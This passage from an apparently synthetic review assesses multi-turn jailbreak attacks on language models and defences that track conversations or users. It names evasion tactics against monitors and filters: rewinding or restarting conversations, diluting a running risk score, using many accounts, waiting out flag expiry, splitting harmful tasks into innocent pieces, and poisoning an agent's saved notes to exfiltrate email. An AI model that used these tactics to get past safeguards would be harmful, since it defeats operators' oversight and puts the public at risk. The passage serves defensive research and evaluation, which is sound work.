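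The shortened version gave the attacker extra tries that the other two groups didn't get. To find the shortest history that works, the attacker replays several candidates against the target, which can take ten or more extra messages, and then continues from a replay that went well. Wei and colleagues say the method isn't meant to save queries. Part of its gain may come from the extra tries rather than the shorter conversation, and giving the other two groups the same number of extra messages would help separate these effects.

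### Comparing the two grids

The experiments by Jain and Novikova agree on one comparison. An attacker with a record of its failures won more often when the defender had lost its record of them, by 25.9 points in one experiment and 15.5 in the other. This agreement carries some weight because the experiments used different tasks, models and judges. But one estimate depends heavily on a single scenario and the other on two old models.

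The sizes of the two effects can't be compared because Jain and colleagues counted wins within 15 rounds of one battle, while Novikova and colleagues counted tasks won at least once in five separate runs. The second rate can't be converted into the first, because tasks differ in difficulty, as MultiBreak's scripts did.

The defenders in the two experiments also forget different things. Jain's fresh defender loses every earlier round, including any in which the attacker made progress, whereas the target in R³ keeps the turns that went well for the attacker and loses most of the others. This selective memory is probably the worst of the three arrangements for a defender, because it preserves the attacker's progress and removes the warning signs. Neither experiment compares selective memory with a fresh session.

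Finally, the grids differ in their second dimension. Jain's attacker always kept its history and only its instructions changed, while Novikova and colleagues changed what the attacker remembered.

### How a refusal in view can help

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which describes an attack on models that call functions, suggests that a refusal in the model's input makes another refusal a natural continuation. The paper gives this as a reason for removing refusals from the history but does not measure the effect.

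Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of the defender's memory in a controlled experiment with nine commercial models and 60 questions, each asking for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. The models received the questions under four conditions: alone, after refusing a more extreme version of the same question, after refusing an extreme request on another topic, and after answering a harmless question.

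An earlier refusal of an unrelated request lowered compliance significantly on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but raised it on Claude Opus 5 by 16.8 points and on Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points. The models differed even more when the refused request was a larger version of the same question. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the questions when asked directly and 65.8% after such a refusal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

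Jordan also found that the harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by an estimated 17.8 points overall. Some of the apparent benefit of a remembered refusal may therefore come from having any earlier exchange in the conversation. Testing a harmless question on an unrelated topic would help, but the experiment didn't include one.

Opus's gains came on mild requests for opinions. On requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, asking for less after a refusal produced no significant gain on any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Attackers who want usable instructions therefore have little reason to leave refusals in the conversation.

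A larger figure comes from a 2025 red-teaming study by Singhania and colleagues, which Jordan cites. Attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations whose first response was a refusal. But models tend to refuse at the first turn when a request is plainly unacceptable, and they would probably have refused such requests in new sessions too, so memory can't explain the whole gap.

### How a long conversation can hurt

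The defender's memory holds its concessions as well as its refusals. Once a model has accepted a premise or given part of an answer, the next request can look like a small addition, which is how the Crescendo attack works.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tracked how often models replied safely over much longer conversations than most tests allow. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons, and had a second copy of each model play a persistent user. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe. The range was 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

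Extra chances for an unsafe reply can't explain this decline, because the figures are rates for individual replies and would stay flat if each reply had the same chance of being unsafe. Increasingly blatant requests don't explain it either, because the simulated user's messages tended to become safer as the conversations went on, according to the same classifier that scored the replies. However, a message that looks harmless can still pursue the original goal by building on earlier turns.

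Salmani and Lewis didn't compare against fresh sessions, so their design couldn't show that accumulated context alone caused the decline, and they don't claim that it did. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so late replies followed failures that most attackers would have counted as wins.

Shorter conversations can deteriorate too. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested requests for medical guidance from people who had said they meant to treat themselves. Of 2,915 conversations that were safe at the first reply, 61.4% later became unsafe. The change wasn't always permanent, since 495 of the 2,521 unsafe second-turn replies were followed by a safe one. The follow-up messages asked for different things from the first, so the result combines the effects of memory and new questions.

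An attacker may not need the whole conversation once it has found the right messages. Wei and colleagues took successful attacks, removed the earliest messages and sent the rest in a new session, where the target wrote new replies. In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, about half of the messages were enough on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with only the final message. These results may slightly overstate how many messages can be removed, because each shorter version had a chance to succeed by luck and the shortest success was counted. The early messages may still have been necessary to find the later ones, much as the red-teamers' conversations were in the M2S study.

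Memory may help the defender when the attacker opens with the forbidden request, because the defender's input then contains its own earlier refusals. It may hurt when the attacker opens with harmless questions, because the input then contains cooperative answers. This would fit the results for ADVERSA, where targets refused more firmly in later rounds, and for the small models that resisted PAIR but gave in to Crescendo. None of these studies changed only the opening, so this remains a guess.

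### When stored notes carry the attack

A defender's memory can also help an attacker that has no memory of its own. If an agent saves notes between sessions, a planted instruction can stay in them until the agent has a reason to act on it. Leong (2026) measured this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, first published in May and since revised.

The attacker places documents that look like internal company rules in a collection that the agent searches, then has no further contact with the agent. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules and save them in its notes. Every session starts with an empty conversation history, but the notes remain. After two sessions of unrelated work, the user asks for a project email in the fourth session. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the email to the attacker's address or passes a confidential document to another unauthorised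 recipient.

Leong tested nine open models in 2,520 attack runs, some with defences and some without. The models saved a note in every run, and the attack succeeded in 1,919 runs, or 76%. This rate can't be generalized to typical models, because Leong chose these nine for their vulnerability in an earlier screening. The test also used a simulated email system and a collection of only three documents, two of them planted, so the agent was almost certain to find the planted ones.

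Filters on the user's messages made no difference, because the instruction arrived in a document. Small classifiers that checked the documents didn't flag it. Adding security rules to the system prompt didn't protect any model whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce. Removing the tool that reads saved notes cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to zero on the seven models with reproducible results.

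That defence also has a weakness, because the original documents may still be available. In a separate test on a hosted service, three models without the note-reading tool searched the collection again and rebuilt the instruction, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. In the main experiment, agents searched the collection during the unrelated sessions in 1,480 of the 2,520 runs. The attack succeeded about as often in runs without such a search, so the notes were evidently enough by themselves. Still, a test of stored notes should remove the planted documents after the first session.

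The revised study includes 29 commercial model versions, most of them tested ten times without added defences. The attack succeeded at least nine times out of ten on 7 of them and less often on another 11. Claude Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save the instruction. GPT-5.4 never sent the email in 40 runs, but the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong asked it to send the email, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs.

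A safe result in the next session therefore doesn't show that the notes are clean. Testers should check separately whether the agent stores the instruction and whether it later acts on it when a task gives it a real opportunity. Testers who want a fresh-session defender should also clear the notes between rounds, because starting a new conversation doesn't erase them.

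## Testing defences that keep track of one conversation

A target model's reaction to a long conversation is hard to predict, because earlier refusals make some models more careful and others less careful. An operator can instead add a component that follows the conversation and decides how to handle each new message or reply. This defence is stateful because its decision on one request depends on stored information about earlier ones.

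To judge a test of a defence that tracks one conversation, a reader needs to know whether the attacker knew of the defence and adapted to it, whether the attacker could rewind or restart the conversation, how old the target models were, and how the defence affected people who had long but harmless conversations. Few published tests are satisfactory on all four points.

### Reading the whole exchange

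One defence gives a classifier (a program that here labels text as harmful or harmless) the whole dialogue instead of only the last message. In Anthropic's earlier system, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply without seeing the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past this system by getting the model to write replies that looked harmless without the prompt. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the prompt first, then checks each piece of the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

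Red-teamers competing for bounties looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five questions scored at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's. The red-teamers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

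That is less than half the rate per query, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The time the attacks took is also some evidence that the new system is harder to break. Four methods worked on all eight questions against the older system, after an average of 27 hours, while the only one that did so against the new system took 100 hours.

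The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first check is a simple calculation on the model's internal activations. No red-teamer found a method that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such a method against an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

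The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original design. That overall rate doesn't show how often long conversations were flagged. If each exchange independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of conversations with 50 exchanges would contain at least one flag. Real flags probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the share lower.

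A model can also assess the conversation itself. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation in the dialogue so far, rates an innocent and a hostile interpretation of the user's aims, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether it answers fully, answers with caution or refuses. Across seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The safety filter Llama Guard 3, adapted for conversations, lowered it only to 55.1%, so access to the earlier turns is evidently not enough.

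TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attacks. It did nearly as well on the other two, cutting the attacks' success rates from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. None of the seven was designed to beat TRACE, though, and Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the assessment's format might manipulate it or avoid the signs it lists.

During attacks, the model recorded at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero regardless of length. Long harmless conversations about sensitive subjects would be a harder test.

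### Adding up small signs

A running score turns each message into a number and keeps only a total. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, use a version in which older messages count for less. If r_k is the risk score of message k, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the total after message t is the sum of λ^(t−k) × r_k over all messages so far. A program can update this total by multiplying the old one by λ and adding the new message's score. They then convert the total to a fixed scale, which doesn't change how conversations rank.

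Suppose the shop from the earlier examples uses λ = 0.8. Its single-message filter blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more, and the shop sends a conversation to a human clerk when the running score passes 1. The customer below has no late parcel.

| Message | What the customer writes | Message score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the shop does about late parcels | 0.10 | 0.10 |
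| 2 | Asks what proof the shop needs | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Asks how many digits an order number has | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Reports a late parcel but has lost the email | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Gives an order number and asks for the code | 0.40 | 1.02 |

None of the five messages would trigger the single-message filter, but the fifth brings in the clerk. An honest customer with a late parcel and a lost email could write the same messages. The score measures how much a conversation resembles an attack, so the shop still needs a way to check the order.

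The decay also limits the total in long conversations. If every message scores r, the total approaches r/(1 − λ), which is 5r here. A customer whose messages all score 0.2 never passes the threshold, while one whose messages all score 0.25 passes it on the eighth message. Without decay, almost every conversation would eventually pass it.

An attacker can exploit the same arithmetic by sending three messages that score zero before the final request, which would leave the total at about 0.72. Rewinding the conversation also works if the monitor calculates the score from whatever message list the client sends. An attacker who deletes the second and third messages still knows the shop's answers, but the final total is only 0.74. A test that allows neither of these moves will overstate how well a running score works.

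### Predicting where a dialogue is heading

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) introduces NBF-LLM, a filter that uses ideas from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within safe limits. It represents the dialogue as a state that changes with every turn. In simplified form, a learned function f predicts the next state from the current state x and the new message u. A second learned function h, the neural barrier function, marks the boundary of the safe region. The filter lets the message through only if the predicted state, f(x, u), is inside that region.

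If a conversation starts in the safe region and every message passes this check, it stays there. But this guarantee applies to the learned representation, so the filter will let a harmful conversation through if the functions place it on the safe side.

Song and colleagues tested NBF-LLM with their fixed MultiBreak scripts of two to six turns, allowing one try each. NBF-LLM lowered the scripts' success rate from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested X-Boundary, a defence by Lu and colleagues that trains the model to separate its internal representations of harmful and harmless content. It lowered the rate on Llama to 18.1%, but they couldn't test it on GPT-4.1 mini because it needs access to the model's parameters. X-Boundary keeps no record of its own and works on whatever conversation the model receives.

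Both defences worked well against requests about hacking, fraud and weapons, but more attacks succeeded when the requests involved regulated advice (such as medical or financial), adult content or harmful speech.

These large drops probably overstate how well the defences work. The scripts were chosen because they worked on undefended models, and a script can't adapt when a filter blocks one of its messages. The test also included no harmless conversations, so it didn't measure how often the defences wrongly block them.

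Miah and colleagues applied the NBF-LLM defence to the same Llama model and ran their seven attacks against it. The table gives success rates by request. ICON and AMA are newer attacks that revise their prompts over many attempts.

| Attack | No defence | NBF-LLM | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 20.8% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
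| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 19.2% |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | 14.5% |

A developer who tested NBF-LLM only against ActorAttack and ICON would have thought it close to a solution, while one who used only X-Teaming would have thought it almost useless. The average therefore depends on which attacks the tester chose.

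NBF-LLM cut successful attacks on Llama by about three-fifths in Song and colleagues' test, but by only a third in Miah and colleagues' test. Live attacks with several attempts may explain the difference, but the two teams also used different judges and requests. Miah and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method and may have spent less effort tuning it. In their test of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the model fully answered 82.5% with NBF-LLM and 93.2% without it. On another collection, NBF-LLM made almost no difference. Both collections contain single prompts, so neither shows whether false alarms build up as a conversation gets longer.

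### Agents that share a record

The running score is part of the larger system that Li and colleagues published in August 2026. Four agents, all built on GPT-5, work on each message. One calculates the score and gives slower or vaguer answers as the score rises. Another writes decoy replies, which look useful but contain nothing harmful. A third keeps a log of the attacker's apparent tactics. The fourth combines their output and chooses whether to monitor, delay, mislead, refuse or escalate, then adds the message and the decision to the shared record. The agents' parameters never change, so everything the system learns about an attacker is in that record.

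In conversations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, the attack success rate against the defence that tracks the conversation stayed below 2% on both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-4, while it rose with length for two defences that keep no record. This is limited evidence for the value of memory, because the attacker had none. Li and colleagues describe an attacker that studies each reply and refines its next message, but their dataset contains 5,200 prompts prepared in advance from 100 harmful requests, so no prompt depends on what the defence did. The prompts range from plain requests to rewordings and ready-made jailbreak prompts.

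The main comparison makes the advantage look smaller. It covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

| Target | Cooperative agents | Best of five simpler defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

The best rival on DeepSeek-V3 only adds reminders to behave safely. Four cooperating agents improved on it by less than one percentage point.

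The paper labels these figures multi-turn success rates, but they are safer to read as averages over types of prompt than as shares of conversations. In 16 of the 18 combinations of defence and model, the figure is within 0.1 percentage points of the plain average of the success rates for original requests, rewordings and jailbreak prompts. If an attack counted as successful after any harmful reply in a conversation, the multi-turn rate could hardly be lower than the rate for one type of prompt in it. On GPT-5, however, the multi-turn rate is 1.1%, while rewordings succeeded 2.3% of the time.

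Li and colleagues ran one live attacker, PAIR, which succeeded 5% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. Those models were older, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests an attacker that reacts to replies does better than the prepared prompts.

On a balanced mixture of attacks and harmless inputs, the system missed 2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless inputs. Average quality scores on ordinary multi-turn dialogues fell from 8.43 to 7.82 on GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 on DeepSeek-V3. Few operators would accept either that rate of false alarms or that drop in quality in a general chat service, though Li and colleagues call the drop marginal.

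### Misleading a suspected attacker

Much of the same team had built a similar defence, HoneyTrap, several months earlier (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It tries to keep a suspected attacker busy with long, professional-sounding answers that lead nowhere, instead of refusing, which would show the attacker that the approach has failed. In one example from the paper, HoneyTrap's replies become more deceptive as its estimate of malicious intent rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55 over three messages.

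The test used 100 saved attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns. With the defence in place, attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.7% on GPT-4, 9.4% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 14.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing defence on each model let through between 11.4% and 26.4% of attacks. With only 100 conversations, the gap is clearly larger than chance only on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

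The paper also reports success rates of 2% to 17% for "adaptive" attacks. These attacks were single prompts prepared with four known strategies. They weren't a response to HoneyTrap, so they weren't adaptive in the sense that Nasr and colleagues use.

The choice of judge is especially important when a defence uses deception. If the attacker uses a model to score replies, as PAIR does, a good decoy might fool that model, and the attacker would then stop early or pursue a useless approach. If the test harness instead gives the attacker the tester's own verdict after each round, the decoy can't fool the attacker, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of deception. If the attacker's fallible judge also decides the final result, decoys that fool it count as successful attacks. As with MemoAttack, the final result needs a separate judge that gives the attacker no feedback.

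A false alarm also does a different kind of harm when the defence responds with a decoy instead of a refusal. Someone who is wrongly refused knows it and can rephrase or complain, but a nurse who asks about dangerous doses and gets a plausible decoy may act on it. HoneyTrap's quality scores averaged 7.1 to 8.4 on 100 harmless conversations, but these covered ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding, which were unlikely to arouse suspicion. The average could also be high even if the system badly misled a few people.

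### When the attacker starts again

The tests gave their attackers very different amounts of freedom, as the table shows.

| Test | What the attacker could adapt to | Rewinding or starting again | Targets | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, exchange classifier | People knew of the safeguards and could learn from failures | Many new attempts | Claude Opus 4 | 0.05% of real traffic flagged by the final system |
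| Miah and colleagues, TRACE and NBF-LLM | Attacks ran live but were not designed against either defence | Some attacks start again after failing | Llama 3.1 8B; TRACE also on Qwen3-8B | Almost no signs flagged by TRACE; single prompts only for NBF-LLM |
| Song and colleagues, NBF-LLM and X-Boundary | Nothing; fixed scripts | No | GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Li and colleagues, cooperative agents | Nothing in the 20-turn test | No | GPT-5, DeepSeek-4; others in the main comparison | 9% false alarms; lower quality scores |
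| Li and colleagues, HoneyTrap | Nothing; saved conversations | No | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | Quality scores for 100 ordinary tasks |

In every design, the record ends with the session. In the shop example, the running score reached 1.02 because four messages came before the request for the code. If the attacker opens a new chat and sends only the fifth message, the score is 0.40.

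Miah and colleagues ran a test of TRACE that approximates an attacker who keeps starting new conversations. They used AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that develops its own strategies and puts each attempt in a single prompt, so TRACE had no earlier dialogue to assess. Against the protected Llama model, the attack succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. Against the unprotected model, it succeeded on 90.8% within ten. A defence that looks strong within one conversation can still fail on many requests when the attacker keeps starting new ones.

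Starting again does make more work for the attacker, because an attack such as Crescendo has to rebuild its context. A defence that cuts conversations short also limits how much context the attack can build. But Wei and colleagues' shortened attacks suggest that an attacker who has already found the right messages often needs only the last few of them.

### Keeping refused exchanges on the server

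Novikova and colleagues suggest countering rewinding by having the provider's server keep its own record of refused or abandoned exchanges, or condense them into a short safety signal for the model or a monitor. The evidence would then remain even if the attacker deleted an exchange from the conversation. A monitor that relied on the client's list would miss the deleted attempts, which were about half of all attempts in R³.

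They haven't tested this proposal. The nearest evidence is their experiment in which the target kept a record of its failed turns and the attack succeeded less often. That result may overstate the benefit, because the attacker didn't try to get around the record.

Matching the record to the right conversation is easy when the server stores the conversation. With a stateless API, the server could compute a fingerprint of the opening messages and look for earlier requests from the same customer that began the same way and then diverged. Changing one word of the first message would break an exact match, and a looser match would sometimes join two unrelated conversations.

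Storage is probably the smallest problem. The server can detect a refusal immediately, but it can detect that the client has dropped an exchange only when the next request arrives without it, so it has to keep every exchange for a while. A service with a billion exchanges a day, at 4 kilobytes of text each, would need about 120 terabytes to keep them for 30 days. If it stored only a fingerprint, a risk score and a category for each exchange, in perhaps 100 bytes, it would need about 3 terabytes. Storing the full text would take much more space for agents that process long documents.

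Privacy is a harder problem. People delete messages because they pasted in a password, named a friend or described an illness, and a record designed to survive deletion would keep those messages too. Zero-retention contracts would rule out keeping the text. Storing only a short signal without the text would reduce both problems, but a user who contests a block, and the employee who reviews it, would then have little to examine.

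False alarms could be the most serious problem. People often edit a message because the model misunderstood it or refused something harmless. If each mistaken refusal raises the running score, someone who is only trying to explain a legitimate question looks increasingly like an attacker, and another refusal becomes more likely.

Attacks are also rare, so most of the conversations that even a fairly accurate monitor flags will be harmless. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor has the error rates that Li and colleagues report for their cooperative agents. Among a million conversations, it would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and flag about 90,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in 900 would be correct. An operator could use these flags to trigger a closer check, but they are probably too unreliable for blocking people automatically.

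Restoring old refusals to the model's input could backfire on some models, as Jordan's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest. Keeping the record in a separate monitor avoids that risk. Neither approach stops an attacker who opens a new session with a different first message, unless the server can link both sessions to the same person.

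## Testing defences that remember across sessions

An attacker can reset a defence that tracks only a single conversation by opening a new chat. Keeping a record across all of a user's sessions prevents this, but the provider has to know which sessions belong to the same person, and mistaken flags against honest users accumulate for as long as the record lasts. A test that counts only stopped attacks will miss both problems.

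### Blocking a user after repeated flags

The simplest defence of this kind counts how often it has flagged a user and blocks them when the count reaches a fixed number. Pfister and colleagues give formulas for testing it in D-SEC, their Dynamic Security-Utility Threat Model. In D-SEC, a prompt and the feedback on it form a transaction, and a linked series of transactions forms a session. The data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Each session is one player's whole run at one level, so it is closer to a battle than to a single conversation.

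D-SEC reduces each session to the number of requests, N, and a marker, B. For an attacker, B is 1 if every attempt failed and 0 if one succeeded. For an honest user, B is 1 if the defence blocked anything and 0 if it blocked nothing. The main measures are:

- attacker failure rate: AFR = P(B = 1), over attackers' sessions
- session completion rate: SCR = P(B = 0), over honest users' sessions
- developer utility: V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

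The developer chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight honest users' convenience gets relative to security. If each attacker gets only one try, the attacker failure rate is 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR).

Another measure, attacks per exploit, is the average number of attempts among attackers who succeed, E[N | B = 0]. Like Nasr and colleagues' median query counts, it is flawed because it leaves out everyone who failed. With all the defences combined, GPT-4o-mini blocked 83% of attackers on a summarising task, and those who succeeded needed 2 attempts on average. GPT-4 blocked 78% in open-ended chat, where successful attackers needed about 87 attempts on average. Judged by attacks per exploit alone, the GPT-4o-mini defence looks about forty times weaker, even though it stopped a larger share of attackers.

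In late 2024, players sent about 280,000 prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. A word filter, a second model call that checked each exchange, and a detailed system prompt guarded the password, separately or together. To see how these defences combine, Pfister and colleagues replayed players' final prompts against all three defences. Blocking a prompt when any one defence rejected it stopped 87% of these attacks but let through only 62% of a set of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, such as questions about ciphers. Blocking a prompt only when all three rejected it let through 99% of the harmless prompts but stopped only 15% of the attacks.

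How often a defence wrongly refuses honest users depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses. In the game's hardest level, which also blocks whenever any one check is triggered, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini wrongly refused about 2% of ordinary chat prompts and 26% to 32% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

Pfister and colleagues then estimated the effect of banning a player once the combined defence had flagged them three times. Of the winning runs whose final prompt had got past every defence, the ban would have stopped 75% before that prompt.

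Those players faced no ban or other penalty for flagged prompts, though, so they could probe carelessly. An attacker who knew about the limit would presumably adapt by making fewer obvious attempts, so 75% is probably too high for that case. Researchers running a live test would have to tell the attacker about the ban or let it find out by losing an account.

The calculation for honest users assumes that the defence wrongly flags each message independently with probability q. The probability that a session of L messages avoids a ban at flag T is then the sum of C(L, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(L − k) for k from 0 to T − 1, where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of L. If sessions have ten messages, a defence that bans at the third flag would ban about one session in 900 when q is 2.2%, GPT-4o-mini's rate for ordinary prompts, and two in three when q is 32.2%, its rate for suspicious-looking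 ones.

This version of the completion rate is more generous than the original because it counts a session as complete even if the defence refused two of its messages. The independence assumption is also doubtful. A teacher preparing a lesson on ciphers, for example, will write many prompts that look suspicious, so mistaken flags and bans will tend to fall on the same few people.

### How much a ban is worth

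A toy model shows how much a ban can limit an attacker. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 1%, and the provider flags half of the failures and bans the account at the third flag. Unflagged failures change nothing, so we can ignore them. The next success or flag is a flag with probability 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.01), or 98.02%. The attacker is banned if three flags come before a success, so the chance of succeeding before the ban is 1 − 0.9802³, or about 5.8%.

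| What the attacker has | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 tries, no bans | 63% |
| One account, ban at the third flag | 5.8% |
| Twelve accounts, same rule | 51% |
| Twelve accounts, provider recognises half of the new ones at once | 32% |

The ban works by limiting each account to about six tries. An attacker with twelve accounts recovers most of what they lost to the ban, and one with seventeen does as well as an attacker who gets a hundred tries with no ban.

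In this model, every try has the same chance of success, so the attacker learns nothing from one account to the next. Failed tries are flagged at random, nobody undoes a success, and new accounts are free. Except in the last row, the provider never links two accounts. An attacker that learns would do better than these figures, and one that has to pay for each account might give up sooner.

Counting flags across sessions gets far more honest users banned than restarting the count each session. Suppose the provider wrongly flags 1% of an honest user's messages and bans users at the third flag. If the count restarts, about one ten-message session in 9,000 ends in a ban. If it carries over, about a third of honest users are banned within 200 messages. The provider therefore has to let old flags expire, which helps an attacker who can wait. A test of such a rule should state how long flags last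 and let the attacker pause between attempts.

Bans matter most against attacks that need many tries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that an automated attack beat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, but that it took hundreds of thousands of queries, raised many flags and ran on accounts exempt from bans. At six tries per account, as in the toy model, the same search would use up more than 100,000 accounts. The result is a fair measure of the classifiers but not of the whole service, and AISI recommends adding monitoring for patterns across many requests.

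### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking pieces

A rule that counts flagged requests is of little use against the attacker that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues test in their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). That attacker triggers few flags because it splits a task into pieces that each look innocent. In November 2025, Anthropic described a real spying campaign whose operators had also divided an intrusion into plausible-looking steps, and it banned the accounts involved.

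A language model generated candidates for the main test by rewriting existing multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to make them harder and more clearly harmful. A candidate qualified only if several capable models agreed on the answer, Claude models with strong safety training refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. About 1% qualified, leaving 50 questions. Many older benchmarks lack such a filter and contain requests that a web search or a weak unguarded model would answer, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking a strong model's safeguards.

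The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, with up to twelve calls to the target per question. The last column gives results for an improved version of the splitting attack, whose basic version reached 45% on GPT-5.

| Target | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

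Splitting helped most against the models that refused most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions when asked directly, and an ordinary jailbreak worked slightly better on it than splitting did. Splitting also helped less on a smaller set of cybersecurity questions, which the models refused less often.

The GPT-5 row overstates the benefit to the attacker because a refusal scores zero. If each question has four options, as in the collection it came from, random guessing would score 25%, almost twice Crescendo's score against GPT-5. The attacker's real gain from splitting is then about 26 percentage points rather than 49, which is still far more than chance would produce on 50 questions.

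GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces. It presumably refused at least some of the rest because they looked suspicious. A monitor that kept those refusals would have had more evidence than the attack's description suggests.

### Finding the suspicious user

Brown and colleagues used AUC, the area under a curve, to measure how well a monitor could pick out such attackers. The curve plots the share of attackers the monitor catches against the share of honest users it wrongly flags as its threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest user. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

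Llama Guard 3, given one request at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

The stateful version keeps a buffer for each user of the 30 requests that look most harmful on their own, taken from histories of 10 to 400 requests. A classifier then processes all 30 together, and if it classifies the user as dangerous, the service denies all further requests from that user.

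| Classifier | AUC, one request at a time | AUC, with the user's buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained five times as much from the buffer, perhaps because it is better at connecting separate requests.

AUC measures how well a defence's scores rank attackers above honest users, but it doesn't show how many attackers the defence would catch at a false-alarm rate an operator could accept. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.86, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest users catches only about 21% of attackers. Published tests should report the share of attackers caught at a stated false-alarm rate as well as the AUC.

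The monitor's task was harder because the simulated honest users also asked biology questions in pieces, but easier because the monitor had trained on attacks from the same generator that produced the test.

Diluting the record with harmless requests weakens detection. A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests can miss the important ones. The buffer keeps them, but dilution still raised the false-alarm rate considerably for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried. A result from one mixture of harmful and harmless requests is therefore not very informative, and a tester should vary the mixture.

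Keeping every message may not help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a 50-item buffer with a monitor that read every incoming message from all sessions in one long input. Both used the same Claude model to give the verdict, and both were tested on two sets of attacks. In the first set, the attacks were hidden among other traffic. In the second, a program had reworded the attacks to look more innocent within any one session. The monitor with the full log caught about half as large a share of the second set as of the first. The log fitted well within the model's input limit, so lost text can't explain the drop. Of the designs tested, only the buffer stayed effective on both sets.

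Each set contained only 54 scenarios, and all the verdicts came from one family of models with first-draft instructions. Azarafrooz presents the results as a rough comparison of designs, and they can't support much more than that. Azarafrooz also warns that when a monitor reads a combined log, messages that are harmless in their own sessions can add up to an instruction aimed at the monitor.

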